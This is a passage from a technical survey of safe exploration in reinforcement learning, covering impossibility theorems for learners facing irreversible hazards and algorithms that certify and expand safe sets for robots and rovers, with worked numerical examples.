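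Sometimes the limit is also uncertain. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give two examples: a self-driving car entering a country with different traffic laws, and a trial to find a safe dose of a new drug. Their algorithm estimates the limit from recent episodes, then adds a margin for caution or subtracts one to encourage exploration. They prove that the total violation over *T* episodes grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. In this total, an episode that is safer than necessary can offset one that breaks the limit. That may be acceptable for fuel consumption or mild side effects, but not for fatal accidents.

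### Risk that accumulates over episodes

A chance constraint usually applies to one episode, but a deployed agent runs many. If episodes fail independently, each with probability δ, the probability of at least one failure in *N* episodes is 1 − (1 − δ)^*N*.

| Limit per episode (δ) | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
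| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

For small risks the total is close to *N*δ, and it cannot exceed *N*δ even if the episodes depend on each other. A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in 10,000 trips therefore needs a limit of about one in a million per trip. A fleet of 100 robots making 100 trips each has the same total risk as one robot making 10,000 trips.

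Changing the period that a criterion covers can also change which option ranks higher. When the designer applied CVaR at 5% to each trip, the long route scored higher. Over 10,000 trips, the long route earns 80,000 points, and the short route earns 100,000 minus 1,000 for each fall. The short route has about ten falls on average, but about 17 on average in the worst 5% of cases. Its CVaR for the whole period is therefore about 83,000, which is higher than the long route's 80,000.

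This assumes that someone puts the robot back on the path after every fall. If the first fall destroys it, the chance that it completes all 10,000 trips on the short route is about 1 in 22,000.

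## Proofs of what a learner cannot guarantee on its own

Even after a designer chooses a safety constraint, the learner must find out which actions satisfy it. If it can do so only by trying them, then in some environments no algorithm can succeed.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 on every later step, the other to a state with a reward of 0 on every later step, and the agent can never leave either state. The agent cannot tell from what it observes beforehand which action is which. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

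Two environments that are identical except that the actions are swapped show why no algorithm solves this problem. The agent has the same information in both, so it picks the first action with the same probability *p*. Over *T* steps, its expected total reward is *pT* in one environment and (1 − *p*)*T* in the other, and the smaller of these is at most *T*/2. The agent's expected regret (the gap between its total reward and that of the best policy) is therefore at least *T*/2 in at least one environment. Learning guarantees usually require regret to be sublinear, which means that it grows more slowly than *T* and the average loss per step shrinks to zero, but no agent can guarantee this in both environments.

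Both environments are deterministic, so the only difficulty is that the agent doesn't know which actions are fatal. Trying an action once would settle the question, but the agent may not survive the attempt. Stochastic environments are harder, because surviving an action that is only rarely fatal reveals little about its risk.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study whether an agent can stay safe by declining to act when unsure. In each round, the agent observes an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, for an average reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Two assumptions help the agent. Similar inputs have similar rewards, with the reward changing by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, and committing is known to give a positive average reward at one familiar input.

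Caution is necessary. Suppose that *L* is 1, that committing earns 1 minus the input's distance from the familiar one, and that this distance exceeds *z* with probability 1/*z* for every *z* above 1. Committing loses at most one point on half of the inputs, but one input in 1,000 lies more than 1,000 away, and the average distance is infinite. An algorithm that always commits in the first round therefore has infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms do this because they start by trying every action once.

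Caution can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Suppose a task lasts 1,000 rounds, every input lies at a distance of 1,000, and committing is equally likely to earn 1 every time or −999 every time. An agent that never commits misses 1,000 points in the good case, an expected loss of 500, while one that commits even once loses at least 999 points in the bad case, an expected loss of at least 499.5. The agent cannot gain evidence by waiting, because it doesn't learn what committing would have earned when it abstains. However, Liaw and Plaut prove sublinear regret for a cautious learner when the distribution of inputs stays fixed as the task gets longer.

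Some assumption about the environment is therefore unavoidable. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming some structure in the unknown dynamics.

### Agents that must try everything

Sublinear regret may be too strict a requirement, since it compares the agent with a policy that had the right answer from the start. Cohen and colleagues show that even a weaker goal, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in.

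Their agent lives a single life without restarts. Its environment can be any whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and need not be an MDP. The value *V*^π(*h*) of a policy π after a history *h* is the discounted average of its future rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *V*\*(*h*) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in this class,

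*V*\*(*h*) − *V*^π(*h*) → 0 with probability 1

as the history grows. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only needs the average of this gap over time to shrink to zero.

The theorem concerns events, such as the robot going over the ledge. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if a recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed course of action, of some length *k*, would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some ε > 0. For the robot, the situation is standing beside the drop, and the course of action is a single step sideways. Cohen and colleagues say that any other event "becomes inaccessible". They also make a "No Heaven" assumption that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, so the agent cannot receive near-perfect rewards forever.

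Under that assumption, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in the environment, then for every event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

Applied to the agent's own destruction, this result means that either something destroys the agent or, from some time on, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause its own destruction with even a small probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had such an opportunity, but an advanced agent in the physical world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself.

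The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the agent has pressed a button nine times without benefit and never presses it again, although it keeps passing the button. Now imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until the tenth press, after which every reward is the maximum forever. The agent never makes the tenth press, so its experience and behaviour are the same in both environments. In the second one, it could have a value of 1 every time it passes the button, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal everywhere must press a tenth time, then an eleventh, and so on. The same argument covers any computable course of action of finite length, starting from any recognisable situation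 that keeps recurring.

If one of these courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving *N* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows, however small the positive number ε is. With ε = 0.0001, the slip probability on the ledge, the agent has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 100,000 attempts.

Occasional random exploration does not make an agent asymptotically optimal in so wide a class. As the first section showed, an agent that explores at rate 1/*t* can miss dynamics that appear only once every 2^*t* steps, so the theorem does not cover it. Asymptotically optimal agents explore more systematically. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. BayesExp and Inq explore when they expect to learn enough from it. Cohen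 and colleagues note that the result holds for all three agents even without the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. It guarantees only that an event happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning accessible in a positive fraction of all steps. Such an agent could therefore avoid a danger that it meets only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

### Ways out of the theorem

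Once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy does equally badly from there, so the gap between the agent's value and the best available value is zero, and the agent counts as asymptotically optimal. Plaut and colleagues object that an agent in Hell would be successful by this standard, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a trapped agent is "(finally) acting optimally". The objection is a good reason not to use asymptotic optimality as a safety goal, but it does not weaken the theorem, which shows that the goal not only permits destruction but also drives the agent towards it. The theorem gives no time scale, so an agent it applies to could still outlast any practical deployment.

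The breadth of the environment class matters more. The proof relies on a world in which the tenth press of a useless button brings endless reward, and few engineers would take that possibility seriously. A reader raised this point in a comment on *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a LessWrong forum post by one of the paper's authors. The reader noted that the class includes universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and that people do not need to explore as if they lived in one. The author replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

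Narrower classes of environments do allow better guarantees. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter asks for a policy whose average reward approaches that of the best policy followed from the start, in every environment of a given class. An agent that falls into a trap is still compared with that best policy. No policy meets this standard for the pair of Heaven or Hell environments, but some policy does for ergodic MDPs. Hutter also proves that if any policy meets the standard for a class, so does the policy that maximises expected reward averaged over the class, with any positive weights. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) extends such guarantees to certain environments that are not MDPs. Roughly, in these environments the agent can still recover after any finite run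 of mistakes, so this guarantee also depends on ruling out permanent harm.

An agent can also escape by giving up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible environment and maximises expected reward under those probabilities. At every step it can take a certain reward of 0.5 or try an action that gives a reward of 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. It initially assigns a 50% probability to the action never giving a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will ever give a reward of 1 drops to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good and will miss the higher reward even if it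 becomes available at step 200.

Stopping like this looks sensible when an action might be fatal, and the researcher Wei Dai asked under the same post why the paper did not simply recommend Bayesian agents. The author answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its initial probabilities, and that almost any policy is optimal for some choice of them. A Bayesian agent that starts out confident that ledges are harmless will walk off one. The theorem does not apply to Bayesian agents, but their safety depends on the initial probabilities their designers give them.

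Rohin Shah, who summarised the paper for a newsletter, agreed with its main point but thought that some exploration can be safe. An agent with a good model can try things it is unsure about while being confident that none will do permanent harm. Shah's example is trying a new food without knowing whether it will taste good, but knowing that it is not poisonous. The agent still needs a safe way to learn which foods are poisonous, such as asking somebody.

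### Asking too seldom

Access to a knowledgeable mentor removes the Heaven or Hell problem, because the agent can ask which action to take, but this may not be enough if the agent is meant to become independent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that faces *T* inputs, one per round, and may query the mentor on any of them. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent sees what the mentor does when queried but never sees the payoffs, because in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was.

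The agent can also generalise. If it applies the mentor's action for one input to another, the payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most *L* times the distance between the inputs. Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than *T*, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as *T* grows, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

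The construction places the inputs at random on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into *f* equal sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there. The safe action always has a payoff of 1. The payoff of the other action is also 1 at the edges of the section but dips to 1 − *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. Because the payoffs match at the edges, the safe action can switch from one section to the next without a jump in payoff. A query in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent can only guess in a section where it has never asked.

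The number of sections, *f*, has to lie between the number of queries and *T*, because with too few sections the agent could ask once in each, and with too many the dips become so shallow that wrong guesses hardly matter. If *f* equals *T* and *L* is 1, an agent that is wrong every time still has at least about a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues set *f* to the geometric mean of the number of queries and *T*. A wrong action then carries an average risk of *L*/(4*f*), and the agent acts wrongly in about half of the rounds in sections without a query. The table shows the results for *L* = 1 and an agent that asks √*T* questions, each in a different section.

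| Rounds | Questions | Sections | Chance that the agent avoids catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | about 32% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 31,600 | about 2% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 0.0004% |

In the middle row, no single mistake has a risk above about 1.6 in 100,000, so the agent could make thousands of them without incident, and its record would look much like the mentor's. It fails because it makes nearly half a million mistakes.

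The inputs in this proof are ordinary random draws, and the result holds even if the agent knows *L* and all the inputs in advance. The problem is hard because the mentor's policy follows a new random pattern in ever finer sections as *T* grows. A human supervisor's rule for when to brake is presumably much simpler. Plaut and colleagues show that the impossibility no longer holds when the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn when there is no danger. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible mentor, but it gives little indication of how often an agent would have to ask a typical one.

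### Certifying safety close to the limit

In all of these results the agent learns by acting, or by asking someone who acts. A learner with a perfect simulator would be much better off. It could place the robot in any state, try any action, see where the robot ends up, and repeat this as often as it liked without breaking anything. Lu and Yi prove that safety can still be expensive to establish under these conditions. For a chance constraint with a permitted violation probability of δ, their lower bound on the total number of simulated transitions *D* includes the requirement

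*D* ≥ *c*|*S*||*A*| / ((1 − γ)ρ²)

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter (100 steps for γ = 0.99). The margin ρ describes how much room the problem leaves: at least one policy has a violation probability of δ − ρ or less. The constant *c* is the same for all problems, but the proof does not give its value. The bound applies to any learner that, on every problem of this kind, returns a policy that is truly within the limit at least two times in three. (Finding a policy with a nearly optimal return adds a separate term.)

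With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the expression is *c* times 10 billion. Shrinking the margin to 0.001 raises it to *c* times a trillion. Because *c* is unknown and may be very small, these figures show how the required number of samples grows but not how many a real project needs.

In the example behind the proof, the agent starts in a randomly chosen state, and each state has one safe action that it must identify. Every action carries some risk of failure, and the constraint limits the probability of a failure within about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.001, the safe action fails with probability 0.25% per step and every other action with probability 0.378%. Over 100 steps, the probability of failure is about 22.1% for the safe action and 31.5% for the others. The limit is 22.2%, so a policy that always picks a wrong action in more than about 1% of the states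 violates the constraint.

The learner therefore has to find the safe action in almost every state. In 10,000 simulated attempts, the safe action fails about 25 times and each of the others about 38 times, but these counts typically vary by five or six either way. With ten actions to compare, 10,000 attempts at each are too few to identify the safe one reliably. Attempts in one state give no information about another, so testing 1,000 states even this much would take 100 million attempts.

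The general formula follows the same pattern. If *H* is the number of steps that matter, the failure probability per step is of order 1/*H*, and the difference between safe and unsafe actions is of order ρ/*H*. The number of samples needed to detect a difference between two small probabilities is roughly the probability divided by the square of the difference, which here is (1/*H*)/(ρ/*H*)² = *H*/ρ² for each state and action. All rewards in the example are zero, so all of these samples are needed to check safety. The bound is nearly tight, since Lu and Yi's learning method comes within logarithmic factors of it under the assumptions described in the previous section.

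Failures in this example are common, and the formula would overestimate the number of runs needed when they are rare. Rare outcomes vary less, so checking one policy against a limit δ with margin ρ takes on the order of δ/ρ² runs. For a limit of one in 1,000 and a margin a tenth of that size, this is about 100,000 runs, whereas 1/ρ² would give 100 million. If the margin stays a fixed share of the limit, the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/δ, as it does under the rule of three.

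A designer can shrink the safety term by accepting a weaker guarantee. Using a margin of 0.01 instead of 0.001 divides the term by 100, but the guarantee is then only that the learner's return will be close to that of the best policy that stays at least 0.01 below the limit. If no policy stays that far below it, the guarantee does not apply.

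## Proofs for learners that expand a known safe region

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has nowhere safe to learn and no warning of danger. A planetary rover, by contrast, usually starts on ground that its designers have checked. It can measure the slope under its wheels, and the ground a metre further on usually slopes by a similar amount. Several algorithms use these advantages to keep a learner provably safe while it explores. They maintain a safe set of the states and actions that the learner has certified as safe so far, and enlarge it gradually.

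### One round of expansion

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives a simple version for a robot on a grid. Every cell *s* has a safety value *g*(*s*), which falls as the slope gets steeper, and the cell is safe if *g*(*s*) is at least a threshold *h*. The robot knows where each action will take it, and it knows a Lipschitz constant *L*, the most *g* can change per unit of distance. It does not know *g* itself, but it can take noisy measurements of it in the cells it visits.

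From its measurements the robot computes a lower confidence bound *l* and an upper confidence bound *u* for the safety value of each cell. It then certifies a new cell *s* if some cell *s*′ in the current safe set satisfies

*l*(*s*′) − *L* · distance(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*

The robot keeps only the passing cells that it can enter from the current safe set and return from without leaving certified cells. It then travels through the safe set to the cell on its border whose safety value is least certain, takes a measurement and begins the next round. Once the uncertainty is low enough everywhere in the safe set, the robot stops exploring and collects rewards there.

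Suppose the threshold is zero and *g* changes by at most 0.08 per cell, the value of *L* in Murali and colleagues' grid test. Ten measurements in and around a cell average 0.35. With the noise level, grid size and 95% confidence of that test, their formula gives a margin of error of about 0.14, so the lower bound is 0.21. Two steps away, *g* could be 0.16 lower, which gives a lower bound of 0.05. This is above the threshold, so the robot can certify that cell without having visited it. Three steps away, the lower bound is −0.03, so the robot has to move closer and measure again. After a single measurement, the margin would have been 0.33, too wide to certify any neighbour. The margin never drops below 0.08, because the estimate for a cell also uses measurements from the cells next to it, where *g* may differ.

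The proof is a short induction. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence bounds hold in every cell at every time. Then a newly certified cell has *g*(*s*) ≥ *g*(*s*′) − *L* · distance ≥ *l*(*s*′) − *L* · distance ≥ *h*, so if the safe set contains only safe cells, it still does after it grows. The failure probability δ covers the robot's whole lifetime. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn against confusing this with a per-step guarantee, under which the risk would accumulate.

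Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulation on Martian terrain data, with a slope limit of 29°, and recorded no violations. An older method they ran for comparison entered one unsafe cell, although it also has a safety proof. Such proofs hold only if the settings suit the environment, and Murali and colleagues had to use different settings for the older method from those its designers reported. Their own algorithm took 0.79 seconds to explore, while the older method took 10.73. They also report that their algorithm certified nearly three times as many safe cells, but their figure of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 cells in the grid, so the difference in coverage is hard to interpret.

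### One successor or many

When transitions are deterministic, the learner has to check only one next state for each action. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause worked out the method for this case in 2016. They assumed that the learner knows where its actions lead, and they estimated safety values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) also assumes deterministic transitions, but its learner starts without knowing most of them. It knows only that similar actions in similar states have similar results, so each transition it has observed limits the result of an untried action to a circle of possible states. The true result must lie where all the circles overlap, and the learner takes the action only if the whole overlap is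 inside the safe set.

One of the robots simulated by Bıyık and colleagues jumps along a line where the ground is firm between −3 and 3 and gets muddier further out, until at 9 the robot cannot move. If two robots start some distance apart and attempt the same jump, they land at most three times as far apart. Suppose a jump of −2 took the robot from position 3 to position 1. The same jump from 3.5 must then land within 1.5 of position 1, between −0.5 and 2.5. That range is all firm ground, so the robot is certain to be able to get back from 3.5 and adds that position to its safe set. This guarantee involves no probability, and Bıyık and colleagues expect any extension to stochastic environments to lose that certainty.

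When an action can have several results, checking only the most likely one is not enough. A step along the ledge takes the delivery robot to the next cell 9,999 times in 10,000 and over the edge once. A learner that checks only the usual result will certify every cell of the ledge, because each one is level and has a way back. If it instead requires every possible result to be safe, as an almost-sure constraint does, it will never step along the ledge. To let the robot use the ledge, the designer needs a rule that permits some risk but limits it.

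### Irrecoverable states and the chance of return

An agent can be doomed before it reaches an unsafe state, like a car that is going too fast to stop before a wall. In a deterministic environment, *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines a state as *k*-irrecoverable if the agent will enter an unsafe state within *k* steps whatever it does. In a stochastic environment an agent may still escape by luck. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) therefore defines a state as *p*-irrecoverable if even the least risky policy has a probability of at least *p* of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. Otherwise the state is *p*-safe. For an action *a* in state *s*, the condition for being *p*-irrecoverable is

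min over π of P(ever reaching an unsafe state | take *a* in *s*, then follow π) ≥ *p*

If the robot takes one step along the ledge and then stands still forever, its total risk is 0.0001. The step is therefore *p*-irrecoverable for any *p* up to 0.0001 and *p*-safe for any larger *p*. The paper also assumes that after a *p*-irrecoverable action, the agent will reach an unsafe state within *H* steps with probability at least *q*, whatever it does next. A learner that looks *H* steps ahead can then detect the danger. The paper outlines this extension but tests only deterministic systems.

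By this definition, a robot halfway along the ledge is safe as long as it never moves again, but then it is useless. This is one reason most methods of this kind also require a way back. Moldovan and Abbeel thought that requiring a certain return was too strict, so they let the designer choose a safety level δ (here a high probability, unlike the small δ above). A policy is δ-safe if, when a recall order arrives at a random time, the robot can get home with probability at least δ. If the delivery robot is halfway along the ledge when the order arrives, it has taken five risky steps and must take five more on the way back. It survives all ten with a probability of about 0.999, which is enough for a safety level of 0.99 but not for 0.9999.

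The required probability covers the robot's uncertainty about its environment as well as chance events within it. Averaging the possible environments into one model can overstate the robot's chance of getting home. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with an abstract example that works like a gate on the way home. Suppose the gate is either always open or always locked, and the robot considers both equally likely. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying is sure to get through. In reality, there is a 50% chance that it will never get home.

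Another of their examples shows a problem with the idea of a safe set. A safe policy and a disastrous one can take the same action in the same state, because the danger depends on both where and how often the agent takes a risk. A set that includes every action with a risk of up to 0.0001 would include each step on the ledge, however often the robot took it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore apply their condition to policies.

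Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check efficiently. This makes it more cautious than δ-safety requires. In one small test world, a move east had an 80% chance of leaving a way back. The stricter condition counted the 20% risk twice, so the explorer made the move only when the required safety level was 0.6 or lower.

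Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could easily enter a crater and get stuck. They measured how much 15,000 steps of exploration reduced the uncertainty (entropy) in the rover's height map.

| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
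| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Ordinary exploration learned the least because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rule based on the averaged model did equally badly even at a level of 0.98, and at a level of 1 the rover could not explore at all. The terrain fully determined the result of each move in this simulation, so the rover was uncertain only about the heights. The experiment therefore shows protection against unknown terrain but not against slips.

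### Practising on something similar

Roderick and colleagues address transitions that are both random and unknown. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, practises safe actions that resemble the ones it will need later. Their example is Philippe Petit's 1974 tightrope walk between two skyscrapers. Anyone planning such a walk would first practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

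The designer supplies an analogy for any two state-action pairs, consisting of a mapping between their possible next states and an upper limit on the total difference between their transition probabilities. The immediately dangerous actions are also known in advance. The learner must learn which harmless-looking actions can lead, perhaps several steps later, to a state where only dangerous actions remain.

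The algorithm admits an action to the safe set only if every possible next state is one from which the agent can continue safely and return. To rule out a next state, the learner must know a number τ such that every transition has probability either zero or at least τ. For every action on the return path that is not yet in the safe set, there must be a similar action inside the set whose transition probabilities differ by at most τ/4 in total. Any result that has probability τ or more for the untried action then has probability at least 3τ/4 for its counterpart, so the learner will observe it after trying the counterpart enough times. The other assumptions are an initial safe set in which the agent can move freely, and a limit on how long it takes to travel between safe states.

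Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. A polynomial in the problem size and 1/τ also bounds the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best safe policy. This bound is very loose, and Roderick and colleagues did not try to tighten it. The number of attempts it allows for each action grows at least as fast as the number of states divided by τ². For 20 states and τ = 0.0001, that is two billion attempts, times an unspecified constant.

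They tested the algorithm in a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and in a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. Neither it nor the safe versions of other methods reached an unsafe state. The table gives the average number of unsafe states that ordinary learners encountered. (MBIE is an optimistic method that explores mainly along promising routes.)

| Learner | Island grid | Platform game |
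|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-max | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| Analogous Safe-state Exploration | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary learners received the same analogies, so the analogies alone did not protect them. The algorithm stayed safe because it also refused to act without a safety certificate. It refuses even when the risk is very small. If the walker slips once in 10,000 steps on the low rope, the algorithm learns that a fall is possible and will never allow the walker onto the high rope.

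### Random moves on unknown ground

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the robot knows the probability of every result of its actions but not which places are safe. As in Murali and colleagues' method, the robot measures a safety value and uses smoothness to extend its estimates. It starts in a set of states that it can be sure of staying in. A new state must be safe, the robot must be able to get back from it, and every place where the robot might end up while trying to reach it must meet the same two conditions.

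To find the states that allow return, the algorithm starts with every state that seems safe as a candidate. It keeps a candidate only if some action there has a positive chance of bringing the robot closer to the old safe set and no chance of taking it outside the candidate region. Removing some states may leave others without a way back, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. A positive chance is enough because the number of states is finite and the robot can keep trying. If a move succeeds 35% of the time and a failed attempt does no harm, the robot needs about three attempts on average and will eventually succeed with probability 1.

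Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials in 8 simulated environments with hazards such as craters and quicksand. Each move had a 35% chance of taking the robot to the cell it intended. If it tried to go up, for example, it had a 32.5% chance of sliding to the upper left instead and the same chance of sliding to the upper right. The comparison method, which Turchetta and colleagues published in 2019, plans as if each move had only its intended result. Shinde and colleagues let it check the next intended cell before each move and replan if that cell looked unsafe.

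| Method | Reached the goal safely | Entered an unsafe state | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring random moves | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |

The gap is too large to be luck, and it shows that checking the intended cell gives little protection when the robot usually ends up somewhere else. But by the rule of three, 80 trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of nearly 4%. The test also involved no rare outcomes, since each of the three possible moves occurred about a third of the time and the robot knew all of them in advance.

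For continuous spaces the algorithm drops the return requirement, so the robot may get stuck, and it checks a predicted range of safety values instead of every possible result. In 425 runs with random movement errors, the robot entered an unsafe state 6.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the method that ignores randomness. It reached the goal 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the other method.

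### Certifying policies by their expected cost

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) also allows random transitions, modeled as Gaussian noise added to unknown dynamics. Before training, the learner samples many possible models of the environment, then narrows them down as data arrive. In each episode, it may use only a policy whose expected cost stays below a tightened limit in every remaining model. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the real environment, so the policy meets the original limit there too.

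The theorem gives a sufficient number of models, which grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. Under illustrative settings, the formula gives 59 models for one dimension and about 490,000 for four, though the researchers found that far fewer worked in practice. Noise helps this proof by blurring the difference between two similar models. Their expected costs become more alike, so the learner can use a smaller safety margin.

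Here the safe set contains policies. The learner starts with policies that are safe under every model it initially considers possible, then expands the set. The result is guaranteed to be nearly optimal only among policies that the learner can reach from the initial ones through a continuous series of safe policies. The method also needs someone to reset the environment after each episode.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the learner stayed within its cost limit throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model did not. A neural-network variant, which the theorem does not cover, also stayed within the limit on a remote-controlled race car. But the guarantee limits only expected cost, so the car can still hit an obstacle in individual episodes.

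| Method | Random transitions? | What the learner knows about transitions | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | No | Similar actions have similar results | Every state visited, with certainty |
| Murali and colleagues | No | All of them | Every state visited, with high probability |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Yes | A probability for each possible model | A set probability of being able to return |
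| Roderick and colleagues | Yes | Analogies and a minimum probability | Every action taken, with high probability |
| Shinde and colleagues (grid version) | Yes | All the probabilities | Every state visited, with high probability |
| *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | A range of possible models and the noise level | Expected cost of every episode, with high probability |

### Where the assumptions fail

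These proofs rely mainly on the safety value changing smoothly, which it doesn't do at a ledge. Suppose the value is 0.5 on the level path and −1 just beyond the edge, and the threshold is zero. If *L*, the assumed maximum change per step, is 0.08, a robot at the edge will certify cells up to six steps past it as safe, since 0.5 − 6 × 0.08 = 0.02. The value actually drops by 1.5 in one step, so *L* would have to be at least that large. But then the robot could not certify any unvisited cell, even on the level path, because 0.5 − 1.5 is below zero.

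Measurements inside the safe set cannot establish in advance that *L* is small, because safety may change steeply just outside that set. They can show that *L* is large if two measured cells have very different safety values. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the violations in their continuous test to poor settings for the statistical model. These settings determine how far the model extrapolates from a safe measurement.

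Designers can sometimes make a safety measurement smoother by changing what they measure. In another experiment, Shinde and colleagues had a simulated robot arm push past bottles without tipping them too far. The tipping angle is zero until the arm makes contact, so they added a term that rises as the arm approaches a bottle. A robot on a ledge could measure its distance from the edge. If it measures only whether it has fallen, every reading from inside the safe set will be the same, so the robot can't use those readings to predict where it would fall.

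An error in the initial safe set can last for the robot's whole lifetime. In the algorithm of Murali and colleagues, each initial cell starts with a lower bound equal to the threshold, and that bound can only rise. If one of those cells is too steep, measurements cannot remove it from the safe set, and the induction proof has no valid base case. An initial set can also be correct but too small for the robot ever to certify a neighbouring cell. Some methods begin with a safe baseline policy instead, but the designer still needs a way to know that the policy is safe.

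The list of possible successors matters just as much when chance is involved. If the designer of the delivery robot leaves slips out of the model, the robot will certify the ledge as safe and fall on about one trip in 1,000. This can happen even if δ is one in a million, because in a method with known transitions δ covers only errors in the safety measurements. Learning the transitions only partly solves this, because the learners of Roderick and colleagues and of Castellano and colleagues can miss any result rarer than the minimum probability the designer assumed.

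The method fails on a hazard that does not resemble its surroundings, even when the robot's sensors work perfectly. For example, a corridor might have one loose floor tile that tips over when the robot steps on it. Measuring the level, firm tiles around it repeatedly only makes the robot more certain that those tiles are level and firm. If *L* is small enough for the robot to explore the corridor, it will certify the loose tile as safe along with the rest, but if *L* is large enough to allow for a loose tile beside a firm one, the robot will never leave its initial safe set. Analogies have the same weakness. In Roderick and colleagues' platform game, the learner treats places with the same type of surface as alike, so it would treat a loose concrete tile like a firm one. The robot would need a sensor that can detect loose tiles, or advice from someone who knows where this one is.

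## Proofs that rely on a known safe policy or a known risk model

A safe set grows one state or action at a time, but designers often know something about the whole task. They may have a complete policy that already works, such as the delivery robot's long route, or a model that gives the probability of every accident. A learner with a working policy can try others as long as the worst plausible estimate of their expected harm stays under the limit. With a risk model, a computer can work out, before the agent starts acting, which actions are too dangerous.

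### Optimistic about reward, pessimistic about cost

In a constrained MDP, the working policy, or safe baseline policy, only has to keep expected total cost strictly below the limit *d*. It does not have to perform well otherwise. For a self-driving car, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule-based controller that puts collision avoidance first and keeps to strict speed limits.

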